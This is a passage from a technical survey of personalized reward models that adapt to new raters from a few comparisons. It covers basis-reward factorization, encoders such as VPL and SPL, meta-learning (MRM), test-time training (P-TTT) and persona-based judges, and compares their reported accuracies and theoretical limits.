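where N is the number of seen raters and m is the number of comparisons from the new one. The formula omits constants and logarithms. The term √(K/m) is the error in placing the new rater, and going from 10 comparisons to 40 halves it. The other term is the error in the shared part of the model. It depends on N and not on m, so a new rater cannot reduce it by answering more questions.

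The proof assumes that f is linear and that the items in each comparison are drawn at random from a sphere. It also greatly overstates N, the number of raters needed. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, D² is about 17 million, far more raters than any preference dataset has. The bound is useful for showing what the error depends on, but not for predicting how many comparisons a real system needs.

PAL's results are more encouraging. In a simulation, 40 comparisons were enough for PAL to predict new raters' preferences about as accurately as those of raters seen in training. Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on a version of TL;DR with artificial preferences, in which most raters want longer summaries and the rest want shorter ones. After ten comparisons from each new rater, PAL reached 92% accuracy, against 55% for a method that treats all new raters alike. This was an easy case, since there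 were only two types of rater and PAL had two prototypes.

Barreto and colleagues studied how to divide a data budget between raters and comparisons. Suppose m seen raters supply n comparisons each. For a given model, the gap between its loss on this data and its loss on the whole population is at most roughly proportional to

√((V_within / n + V_between) / m)

V_within measures how much the loss varies among one rater's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. More comparisons per rater shrink only the V_within term. Even with unlimited comparisons from each person, √(V_between / m) remains, and only more raters can reduce it. This is a problem for TL;DR, where the models tested on unseen raters are trained on 20 people.

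Learning basis rewards requires at least a few comparisons from each rater, because factorization depends on patterns in which preferences go together, and a single choice provides no evidence of them. The bound therefore does not show how to divide comparisons among raters for this purpose, since for a fixed number of comparisons it is lowest when each one comes from a different rater.

Barreto and colleagues also tested their method on simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With 32 learned basis rewards and ten comparisons per rater, the model predicted about 70% of the choices made by 500 new raters. Accuracy rose with the number of raters in training, as the theory predicts.

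### Tastes that the basis rewards miss

Fitting the weights can only recombine what the basis rewards measure. Suppose a rater cares most about whether an answer cites its sources, but the basis rewards measure only conciseness and formality. When two answers differ only in their citations, the score differences are (0, 0). The margin is zero for any weights, so the model can only guess which answer the rater prefers.

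More comparisons do not help when a rater cares about something the shared components don't capture, such as the quality of citations. If formal answers happen to cite sources more often, the fit will give formality a large weight, and the model will predict some of the rater's choices correctly. It will fail whenever an informal answer has better citations. Further comparisons make the estimate of the best available weights more precise, but those weights still reward formality instead of citations.

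The simplex constraint also excludes other tastes. If a pair of responses has score differences of (+1, +0.5), a rater with true weights (−1, 1) has a margin of −0.5 and prefers the second response, but none of the weights LoRe permits can make this margin negative. PReF could represent this rater. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in PAL, which cannot generalize to people whose ideal points are not weighted averages of the prototypes. They suggest learning new prototypes as such people arrive.

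Whether the basis rewards cover a rater's taste depends on how developers learn them. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary pooled model on their simulated raters and then refitted its final layer to each new rater. The refitted model did no better than the pooled one, which they take as a sign that features learned without rater identities do not capture the differences between people. Another possible explanation is that ten comparisons are too few to fit the final layer, which has many more than 32 weights.

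Basis rewards may carry over to people unlike those in the training data. Shenfeld and colleagues learned theirs entirely from language models that played raters with tastes such as brevity or informality. They then fitted weights for 28 human volunteers, using 15 comparisons each. The volunteers preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%). The simulated tastes evidently overlapped with real ones, but the test did not include a pooled reward model, so some of the improvement may have come from changes that almost everyone would like.

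### When the seen raters are diverse enough

The seen raters can also be too alike for training to recover the basis rewards correctly. Suppose there are two basis rewards and every seen rater has weights (0.5, 0.5). If training makes R_1 too high for some response and R_2 too low by the same amount, the errors cancel in every seen rater's score, so no amount of data from these raters can reveal them. The score for a new rater with weights (1, 0) would include the full error in R_1. If half the seen raters had weights (1, 0) and half had (0, 1), their comparisons would reveal both errors.

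Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, formalizes this idea by requiring the raters' weights to cover every direction in which an error in the basis rewards could change somebody's best response. This requirement is met if the matrix w wᵀ, averaged over the raters, has full rank, meaning that no direction is missing. In the example, the average has rank one for the identical raters and the full rank of two for the mixed population.

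Kang measures success by regret, the reward lost when the model's top choice is not the rater's favourite response. A simple learner repeatedly picks a rater and a prompt, offers some responses, records the rater's choice and refits the model. Kang proves that if the diversity condition holds, the learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the condition fails, then in the worst case every learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

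The theorems assume that the linear formula is correct, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two responses, and that the set of raters is finite. They also assume that the set of possible models is compact (closed and bounded) and varies continuously, and that each rater's best response to a prompt beats every alternative by at least some fixed amount. This last assumption is hard to satisfy with real text, because changing a comma produces a response that is almost equally good. Kang suggests treating differences too small to notice as no difference.

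The claim of necessity is weaker than it sounds, because Kang counts regret only for the raters who supply the comparisons. An error that leaves all their scores unchanged also leaves their favourite responses unchanged, so it adds no regret. Given the compactness and the fixed gap, there appears to be no case in which the condition can fail. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance assumes only the two regularity conditions, not diversity. The simulations don't test necessity either, because they use only a diverse population, with ten raters and 400,000 rounds.

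For a cold start, diversity matters because of people outside this set, whom the theorems do not cover. The example of the cancelling errors does apply to them, and it suggests that developers should check whether the seen raters' weights vary in every direction before relying on the basis rewards for a new rater.

### Results on simulated raters

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM. In the most diverse setting, LoRe reached 93.3% accuracy on unseen raters after nine comparisons from each, while the pooled model reached 86.4% and PAL reached 86.5%. LoRe made about half as many errors as either.

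PersonalLLM suits LoRe unusually well because its simulated raters score responses with weighted averages of ten reward models, which matches LoRe's formula, including the simplex constraint. A basis of ten rewards can therefore in principle represent every rater exactly. The most diverse setting is even easier, because LoRe only has to work out which of about ten types a new rater belongs to, and nine comparisons could in principle distinguish many more types than that.

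Even in these favourable conditions, the advantage disappeared when Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison. They trained the same kinds of model on PersonalLLM, but fine-tuned an entire small language model instead of fitting a linear layer to fixed embeddings. The table gives accuracy on unseen raters in both studies.

| Simulated raters | Pooled (Bose) | LoRe (Bose) | Pooled (Lee) | LoRe (Lee) | PReF (Lee) |
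|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 81.1% |
| Moderately diverse | 87.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 82.4% |
| Nearly uniform | 93.1% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 92.5% | 90.4% |

In the rerun, LoRe did worse than the pooled model in every setting. In the most diverse setting it was also slightly behind on seen raters, at 89.4% against 90.3%, so adapting to new people was not its only difficulty. PReF scored 94.4% on seen raters, well above the pooled model, but 13 points lower on unseen ones. Its basis rewards were evidently good, but a few comparisons were not enough to fit unconstrained weights reliably. Lee and colleagues' own method, which infers a new rater's weights using patterns learned from the seen raters, reached 95.1%, which supports using a prior.

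Barreto and colleagues set a harder test with the same ten reward models. They treated each model in turn as the new rater and the other nine as the seen raters, so the new rater was no longer constructed as a mixture of the seen ones. They also discarded pairs on which nearly all the raters agreed. After 50 comparisons, their factorized model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. This is more reassuring than a high score on mixtures, although 50 comparisons is a lot to ask of a new user.

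### Recalling shared factors from a short history

A new rater may have made no comparisons but left other evidence, such as past messages or reviews. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared LoRe, PReF, PAL and other personalized reward models with a ranker that needs no labelled comparisons from the user. Each method chose the best of 64 candidate texts. The ranker did about as well as the strongest reward model on all three datasets.

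*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, October 2026) applied a similar division between shared and personal parts to language models themselves. Developers can personalize a language model by training a separate set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each user. Sui and colleagues found that these adapters have a lot in common. On four tasks, 32 directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, while random directions accounted for less than 1%.

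Their method, LINEUP, learns a bank of 32 shared factors. It uses the user's history to select candidate factors and the current request to decide how to combine them. LINEUP then fits eight numbers to the user's history, compared with 4.19 million for a private adapter. The histories consist of past inputs and the user's own outputs, not comparisons between responses, and the researchers did not test the method on a reward model.

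With a single history record, LINEUP reached 80.6% accuracy on a classification task. A private adapter reached 79.3%, and a model trained for the task without personalization reached 78.3%. A full history raised LINEUP's accuracy to 82.2%.

Most of the benefit came from choosing the right shared factors. On another classification task, the unpersonalized model's accuracy was 47.0%. Recalling and combining factors raised this to 63.4% before LINEUP fitted anything to the individual user, and the eight-number correction added another 1.1 points. With randomly selected factors in place of the recalled ones, accuracy fell to 49.7%.

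## Models trained to adapt from a handful of examples

LoRe's training fits the basis rewards to the seen raters but doesn't prepare the model for a new rater with only a few comparisons. Developers can use meta-learning to simulate the cold start during training. They adapt the model to a few of a seen rater's comparisons, then train it to predict that rater's other comparisons. MeLU did this with film ratings. Some reward models use meta-learning to train an encoder, a network that turns a new rater's comparisons into a numerical summary of that person's taste. Others use it to find a starting point from which the model can adapt to a new rater in one or a few small updates.

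### Encoding a rater's comparisons

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPL, whose encoder several later papers use as a baseline. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding. A small network processes each of the rater's comparisons, and an attention layer combines the results. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance s² for every position in a latent code z, a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers. The system draws z from the normal distribution with these means and variances. The reward model takes z as input along with the prompt x and response y, and outputs the score r(x, y, z).

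Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to minimize

−log σ(r(x, preferred, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + β · ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + s_j² − 1 − ln s_j²)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second is a penalty on the code, weighted by β. The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, which makes the code random noise unrelated to the rater. Moving one mean from 0 to 1 adds 0.5β to the loss. Training therefore tends to remove anything from the code that does not improve predictions. Adapting to a new rater takes one pass through the encoder and no further training.

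Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated raters built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 graded responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated rater cares about only one of these qualities. In the version with two types of rater, one prefers the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. They removed every pair on which the two types agree, so a pooled model can do no better than chance. With GPT-2 as the language model, the pooled model scored 49.8% and VPL 74.8%. With all four types, the scores were 53.5% and 61.5%.

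This cold start is easy because the test raters belong to the same types as the training raters, and with two types that always disagree, a single comparison is in principle enough to tell them apart. The comparisons also come from a fixed pool of 100, so the encoder can learn during training what each answer implies about the rater. Poddar and colleagues liken using this pool to asking every new user a few questions from a standard survey. They also set β to zero on this dataset, which removes the penalty.

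VPL handled unreliable answers well. When the researchers reversed 25% of the answers that the encoder received, it still beat the pooled model, and longer lists of comparisons made it more robust. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information and VPL did about as well as the pooled model, as a personalized model should when it has learned nothing about the rater.

Using the scores for reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because comparisons do not fix the scale of a reward. One rater's code may produce much larger score gaps than another's. Poddar and colleagues replaced each score with the average probability of being preferred to a sample of alternatives, which always lies between 0 and 1. This improved results in simulated robot tasks.

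### Predicting directly from the examples

A model can also use a new rater's examples without compressing them into a code. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to do this. GPO combines the embedding of each example with its known preference score. The transformer takes these examples as input together with the responses it has to score, whose preference scores are left blank. It isn't given the order of the examples, so shuffling them doesn't change its predictions, and each prediction depends only on the examples and the response being scored.

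In each training round, the researchers picked a group, divided its data at random into examples and targets, and trained the transformer to predict the targets. The number of examples varied between rounds, so the model learned to work with few or many.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on surveys, treating each multiple-choice answer as a response and the share of a group choosing it as the preference score. One dataset covers 22 US demographic groups, and the other covers 14 countries. After training on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups, GPO predicted the answers of the remaining groups from 15 or 20 example questions. It scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method on the US data and 8.4% higher on the international data. Training on more groups improved the results.

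They also tested GPO on individuals, using 12 answers from each person to predict 18 others on the same topic. It again did best across 15 topics. Unlike VPL's tests, these used people who were not in the training data, but short survey answers are much simpler than the responses reward models usually judge. In Cai and colleagues' experiments on PRISM, neither GPO nor VPL improved on the pooled model for unseen raters.

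### Why an encoder's code can go unused

An encoder is useful only if the reward model uses its code. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL's reward model often doesn't, a failure called posterior collapse. The encoder outputs the same means and variances for every rater, so the personalized model becomes a pooled one.

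Collapse can begin early in training, when the code is still mostly noise. The reward model receives the prompt and response, so it can reduce its loss by learning what most raters like. If it learns to ignore the code, the prediction errors no longer give the encoder useful feedback, leaving only the penalty, which pulls every mean towards 0 and every variance towards 1.

Lowering the penalty does not necessarily help. In Kim and Kim's tests with four types of simulated rater, VPL collapsed with both language models at all three values of β, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. Sparse data make the problem worse in principle, because a few ambiguous comparisons give the encoder little information about the rater.

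Kim and Kim diagnose collapse by inventing an opposite rater, who reverses every choice that a real one made. If the encoder gives both raters the same code, it has learned nothing about preferences. In runs that had not collapsed, the means of the two codes had opposite signs and the variances were nearly equal. Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to produce this pattern by adding the loss

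½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variances, η is a constant, and the subscript marks the opposite rater. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for two that point in opposite directions, so the first term is 1 when the codes are identical and 0 when they are exact opposites. The opposite rater may have absurd preferences, such as favoring false answers over true ones, but it is used only for training.

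SPL also passes the code through a flow, a series of transformations that turns its normal distribution into a more flexible one that can have several peaks. The flow shifts the code using information that reverses when the choices are reversed, and stretches it using information that stays the same. The reward model also uses the code to rescale and shift the features of a response, which lets it reduce the code's influence when the code is uncertain.

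The table gives accuracy with the four types of simulated rater.

| Language model and comparisons per rater | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, up to 8 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, up to 8 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, 2 to 4 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 58.1% |

SPL did not collapse in any of these tests, but its advantage over the pooled model fell from 4.5 points to 1.2 when each rater supplied only two to four comparisons. With two types of rater, SPL gained only about one point. On the same data, most positions in VPL's code varied from rater to rater in some runs, yet VPL was no more accurate than the pooled model, so a code that varies may still not help prediction.

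The swap loss's contribution is unclear. Leaving it out reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 62.1% with the larger language model and from 61.6% to 58.5% with the smaller one. The flow appears more important, since versions without it did no better than a pooled model with the larger language model.

### Learning a starting point

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, the algorithm behind MeLU. MAML searches for starting parameters θ that ordinary training can quickly adapt to a new task, and it does not need an encoder. For a reward model, each rater is a task.

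Training has two loops. The inner loop takes a seen rater i and adapts the parameters to the support set, a few of that rater's comparisons:

θ_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ; support set)

The gradient ∇L_i gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way, and α sets its size. The outer loop then measures the loss of the adapted parameters on the query set, which contains other comparisons from the same rater, and moves the starting parameters to reduce it:

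θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ_i L_i(θ_i; query set)

In this formula β is the step size of the outer loop, not VPL's penalty weight. The outer gradient is with respect to θ, not θ_i, so it must account for how changing the starting point would change the inner step. This produces a starting point that works well after adaptation, which may not be the one that works best before it.

The two-basis-reward example shows why the starting point matters. The new rater's first comparison had score differences of (−1, +2), and the second had (+1.5, −0.5). Suppose the model takes one gradient step on the first comparison, with α = 0.5, and then predicts the second.

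| Starting weights | Weights after one step | Chance given to the rater's second choice |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.50) | 35% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.31, 0.88) | 51% |

Starting from zero, one comparison makes the first weight negative, which implies that the rater dislikes whatever the first basis reward measures. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the same comparison lowers the weight but leaves it positive, which is more sensible. The starting weights act as a prior. If the second comparison were in the query set, the outer loop would raise the first starting weight, because that would have improved the prediction. Over many raters, these adjustments produce starting weights that suit the population.

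### Meta Reward Modeling

In January 2026, Cai and colleagues applied MAML to basis rewards in a method called Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). The inner loop keeps the basis rewards fixed and updates the rater's weights with one gradient step from a shared starting vector, w₀. The outer loop updates both w₀ and the basis rewards. MRM therefore trains the basis rewards to be useful after one step of adaptation, whereas LoRe trains them to fit seen raters while learning those raters' weights. To get a new rater's weights, MRM takes one or a few gradient steps from w₀.

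MRM uses only two basis rewards. During training, it puts 10% of each seen rater's comparisons in the support set and 90% in the query set. The inner loop therefore has to adapt from fewer comparisons in training than an unseen rater later supplies.

An average over raters can hide poor results for people with unusual tastes. The outer loop therefore gives more weight to raters whose query loss L_i is high, by minimizing

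Σ_i σ((L_i − τ) / γ) · L_i

The threshold τ is set so that a chosen share of raters, here half, lies above it, and γ, here 0.5, controls how sharply the weight rises. If one rater has a loss of 0.9, another has 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40, a mild preference for the harder rater. When Cai and colleagues used a stronger preference, concentrating on the hardest tenth of raters, overall accuracy fell and the worst-served raters did not benefit. A likely reason is that some raters are hard to predict because they choose inconsistently, and extra weight on them cannot help.

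The researchers then removed each part of MRM in turn and measured accuracy on unseen PRISM raters, averaging over 20 random splits of the raters.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full MRM | 64.9% |
| No extra weight on hard raters | 64.5% |
| One scoring network instead of basis rewards | 63.8% |
| No meta-learning | 63.1% |

Meta-learning made the largest difference, 1.8 points. Without it, MRM would have scored below the pooled model, which reached 64.2% in the same experiments. However, the version without meta-learning fits each rater's weights independently. The ablation does not include the simpler option of starting each new rater from the average weights of the seen raters, so it does not show whether MAML is necessary.

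Increasing the number of basis rewards in MRM from one to two improved accuracy slightly, and adding more brought almost no further gain. With only one, MRM, like LoRe, is in effect a pooled model unless a rater's weight becomes negative. If that version does almost as well as the full method, most of MRM's accuracy comes from learning good shared scores, and adapting them to individuals adds little.

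### Putting the examples in the prompt

The simplest way to personalize a language model is to put the rater's past comparisons in the prompt and let the model work out what they imply. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao et al., September 2026) reported that reward models trained this way often miss the most important information, namely which response the rater preferred.

In one test, researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on enough of the examples that the rater's preference on a new pair should reverse. Among pairs the model had originally predicted correctly, it changed its prediction in only 14% of cases on average. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help, and on one dataset it made the model even less responsive to them.

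With two types of simulated rater, a small Qwen model scored 48% on its training data without examples and 97% with them, so it was using the examples. But it scored only 53% on new prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned shortcuts, such as recognizing questions from a rater's history, instead of learning how preferences carry over to new responses.

Their alternative, P-TTT, is a form of test-time training, in which a model changes some of its own parameters as it processes new data. It changes one weight matrix, W, in every sixth layer of the network. For each of the rater's comparisons, the update is

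W ← W + η v (k_preferred − k_rejected)ᵀ

The vectors k are the network's internal activations at the end of the two responses. The vector v comes from the reward model's final layer and gives the direction that raises the score, and η sets the size of the update. When the model scores a new response, it applies the altered matrix only at the end. This raises the score if the response resembles those the rater preferred and lowers it if it resembles those the rater rejected.

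For a single layer, the method reduces to the formula adapted from recommender systems, r_u = b + p_u · φ, where φ is the activation at the end of the new response and p_u is proportional to the sum of the differences k_preferred − k_rejected. Reversing every label flips the sign of p_u. Adaptation takes one pass over the examples and does not require backpropagation through the network.

P-TTT changed its prediction in 78% of the label-swapping cases. Wang and colleagues also compared its accuracy with that of other methods, giving each of them four comparisons per rater. These are the results with the Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters:

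| Method | Two types | Four types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The methods ranked similarly with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, where P-TTT came first on every dataset and was 2.3 to 5.1 points more accurate than the next-best method. Removing either of P-TTT's two special features lowered its accuracy. With two types of rater, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 50.1% when the researchers used an update rule designed for predicting the next word, and to 59.5% when they updated and applied the weights at every word instead of only at the end of each response.

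These results provide little evidence about new raters, though. The datasets with two and four types use the same types in training and testing, and only the prompts are new. PersonalLLM has 100 seen raters and 20 unseen ones, and the reported accuracy combines the two groups. All the raters are simulated, and their examples come from a shared pool of 100 comparisons, as in the VPL experiments.

The VPL row also suggests that these gains are fragile. On a version of the two-type dataset where pooled models score about 50%, VPL reached 75% in the original experiments but 50% in those by Wang and colleagues, who used a different language model and four comparisons per rater instead of eight. VPL's code may have collapsed again, or VPL may need more tuning than they gave it, but a method this sensitive to the setup is hard to trust with unfamiliar raters.

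### Cost, further examples and overfitting

Adapting any of these methods to a new rater takes less work than training a separate reward model. The methods differ in what the system has to do and store.

| Method | To add a rater | To keep for that rater |
|---|---|---|
| VPL and SPL | One pass through the encoder | A latent code, typically about 1,000 numbers |
| GPO | Embed the examples | The embedded examples, to read again for each prediction |
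| MRM | One or a few gradient steps | Two weights |
| P-TTT | One pass over the examples | A change to one matrix in every sixth layer |

Lee and colleagues combine the designs by using an encoder to estimate a new rater's weights on basis rewards in a single pass. P-TTT scored responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the examples in its prompt, because it did not have to read the examples with every new response. It was 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning a whole reward model for three steps, but that test repeated the fine-tuning for every prediction. A real service could fine-tune once per rater and store the result.

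Most of the computation happens earlier, in training the shared part. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) illustrates the trade-off, although it concerns agents in simulated tasks, not raters. Meta-learning took 90,000 practice runs. An agent trained from scratch needed about 2,000 runs to match what the learned starting point achieved immediately, so meta-learning saves runs overall after about 45 new agents. Practising on a new agent's own task for 100 runs did not improve the result. For a reward model with thousands of users, the initial computation is easy to justify, but developers should still check whether adaptation improves on the starting point.

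More examples help every method, but at different rates. In tests on unseen raters, Cai and colleagues found that GPO and VPL made better use of a few comparisons than LoRe, which improved noticeably only when it had more. MRM did better than all three, especially with very few comparisons. An encoder has learned during training how to interpret a short list, while LoRe has to fit each new rater's weights without that training. Fitting has an advantage with a long list because it can keep improving the weights until they match the rater's choices as well as the basis rewards allow. P-TTT may need adjustment for longer lists because it adds up the updates instead of averaging them. Forty consistent comparisons would change the scores about ten times as much as four, and Wang and colleagues tested only four.

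A model may overfit a new rater's few examples, as in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where separate reward models trained on 15 or 20 examples per group predicted poorly. MRM limits this risk by fitting only two weights from a sensible starting point. Encoders do not overfit in the usual sense, because their parameters do not change when a new rater arrives, but they can still infer the wrong preferences from an unrepresentative set of examples.

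Meta-learning can also overfit to the seen raters. The model then learns to recognize the people or questions in its training data instead of learning how to adapt, so it fails on new ones even if it uses their examples carefully. The Qwen model's fall from 97% to 53% came from a similar shortcut. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) reports another such failure, in an attempt to learn a shared way of personalizing a frozen language model's prompts. Training on more raters makes such shortcuts harder to learn, but the UltraFeedback tests have only two or four types of rater.

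## Describing a new rater in words

The methods so far turn a new rater's comparisons into numbers, such as weights or a latent code. A system can instead turn the comparisons into a short written profile, which a language model reads before judging two responses. That model may be a reward model or a judge model, which compares the responses in text.

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the profile of a PRISM participant who likes "detailed, balanced responses avoiding definitive statements when there's uncertainty". Suppose this person asks whether Jesus is the Son of God. One answer explains that Christians believe he is. Another adds that Judaism and Islam do not share this belief. A judge model given this profile should favour the second answer. If the profile described someone who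 wants brief answers, the model should favour the first.

### SynthesizeMe: guessing at reasons and checking them

A comparison records which response a rater chose but not why. Someone who picks the friendlier and more detailed of two recipes may care about only one of those qualities. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, deal with this by having a language model guess at the reasons and then testing the guesses. Their method puts a rater's conversations in order of time. It uses the first half for guessing and the next fifth for checking, and the researchers keep the rest for the final test. It has four steps:

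1. A language model reads a prompt and two responses without seeing which one the rater chose. It speculates about what the rater cares about and predicts the choice. The system discards any reasoning that led to a wrong prediction.
2. The system does this ten times with random subsets of the comparisons. It keeps the set of reasoning that best helps the model predict the choices reserved for checking.
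3. The language model turns the surviving reasoning into a persona, a paragraph or so about the rater.
4. With the persona in the prompt, the system runs another ten trials to find the past comparisons that work best as examples.

The result is a prompt containing the persona and the chosen examples.

The check is weak when a rater has supplied little data. The median Chatbot Arena rater in the study has seven comparisons, which leaves one or two for checking. A set of guesses no better than a coin toss will predict two choices correctly a quarter of the time. With ten independent sets, the chance that at least one gets both right is 94%.

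Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, which they built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They kept raters with at least five comparisons and questions on which reasonable people might disagree. They also dropped every pair of answers on which five judge models all agreed. This left 131 raters from Chatbot Arena, 89 of them in the test set, and about 720 from PRISM, 378 of them in the test set. The table gives accuracy with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

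| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no personalization | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Judge with persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Judge with both | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

With the larger model, the persona alone did slightly worse than no personalization, and adding it to the examples did not help. The smaller model benefited more, especially when it wrote personas using instructions that the researchers had tuned with the larger model. With those instructions, it reached 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and 55.2% on PRISM. The margin of error is about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and a little over 1 on PRISM.

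The pooled model still beat the best personalized judge by about 6 to 10 points. The comparison favored the pooled model, which had trained on thousands of comparisons from the same two sources, and the filtering had removed the pairs that judge models find easy. But a developer with that much data would do better to train a pooled model than to write personas for a judge. Ryan and colleagues also trained reward models that take SynthesizeMe's prompts as input. These scored higher than the pooled model in three of six tests, but the improvements were within the margin of error.

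On Chatbot Arena, each additional comparison from a rater raised the judge's accuracy by about 0.8 points. There was no such trend on PRISM, possibly because extra comparisons there often come from the same conversation and add little new information.

### PLUS: rewarding summaries that predict choices

In SynthesizeMe, the language model that writes the persona does not learn from its mistakes. PLUS, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains a summarizer for this job together with the reward model that reads its summaries. The summarizer reads two to four of a rater's past comparisons and writes a summary z, usually of fewer than 50 words. The reward model then scores two new responses with the summary in its prompt, and the summarizer receives the reward

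log σ(r(x, preferred, z) − r(x, rejected, z))

This reward is the negative of the Bradley–Terry loss. A summary that leaves the two scores equal gets −0.69, and one that makes the rater's preferred response score 3 points higher gets −0.05. Reinforcement learning makes summaries like the second more likely. Training alternates between the reward model and the summarizer, so the reward model learns to use the summaries while the summarizer learns to write more useful ones.

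In a toy dataset, half of the simulated raters prefer to read about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summarizer sometimes wrote that the rater liked "short, factual information", which was true of the chosen text but useless for predicting the rater's next choice. After training, it wrote that the rater was interested in cats and not in dogs.

Nam and colleagues then used the simulated raters built from UltraFeedback, with a reward model of half a billion parameters and a summarizer of three billion.

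| What the reward model reads | Two types of rater | Four types of rater |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater (pooled) | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Past comparisons | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Summary from an untrained summarizer | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The rater's true preference | 69.1% | 70.6% |

With two types of rater, PLUS's summaries were as useful as being told the answer. Training the summarizer also worked better than having a stronger model, GPT-4o, write the summaries. With a larger reward model, PLUS reached 69.9% accuracy with two types of rater and 62.5% with four, compared with 59.3% and 60.8% when GPT-4o wrote the summaries.

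Wang and colleagues retrained PLUS with the same small reward model and found much smaller gains. With two types of rater, PLUS scored 51.8% and their pooled model scored 49.9%. With four types, PLUS led by only half a point. The two studies evidently used different versions of the data, since their pooled models differ by 8 points on the two-type test. Nam and colleagues also warn that training two models against each other can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Even so, the gain with two types fell from 11 points to 2, so it can't be relied on.

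The PRISM results are more relevant to a cold start, and they are discouraging. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 participants. On new conversations with the same people, PLUS scored 62.9% and the pooled model 59.8%. On 308 people absent from training, PLUS fell to 59.7% while the pooled model scored 62.9%. The untrained summarizer's summaries did better than PLUS's, at 62.3%. Nam and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too small for the variety of tastes it contains. The summarizer and reward model may also have adapted to the people they trained on, a risk that also affects meta-learning. Nam and colleagues base their claim that PLUS is robust with new users mainly on a version of the toy dataset with unfamiliar animals.

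### P-GenRM: personas with a scoring rubric

SynthesizeMe writes one persona per rater and uses it for every question. But a person may want a short answer about train times and a long one about free will. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a new analysis for each question. The model reads three of the rater's past choices, describes the rater, lists criteria with percentage weights, and marks each response out of ten on every criterion. The response's score is the weighted average of these marks.

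The paper includes the rubric the method produced for one rater who had asked whether people are really responsible for their immoral actions. The table applies this rubric to two imaginary answers, one that briefly says yes and one that sets out several philosophical views. The marks and the second rater, who cares mostly about clarity, are also invented.

| Criterion | Weight, real rater | Weight, invented rater | Mark, brief answer | Mark, broad answer |
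|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and depth | 30% | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| Accuracy and nuance | 25% | 10% | 5 | 8 |
| Clarity | 20% | 60% | 9 | 6 |
| Philosophical engagement | 15% | 0% | 3 | 8 |
| Tone and safety | 10% | 10% | 8 | 8 |

For the real rater, the brief answer scores 6.1 and the broad one 7.3. For the invented rater, the scores are 7.9 and 6.6, so the verdict reverses even though the marks are the same.

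The weights look more precise than they are. In the same analysis, the model wrote that this rater's weight on "values" rises to 30 for ethical topics, then gave "values" a weight of 5. When the same person asked for music recommendations, the model dropped philosophical engagement and added creativity and variety as criteria.

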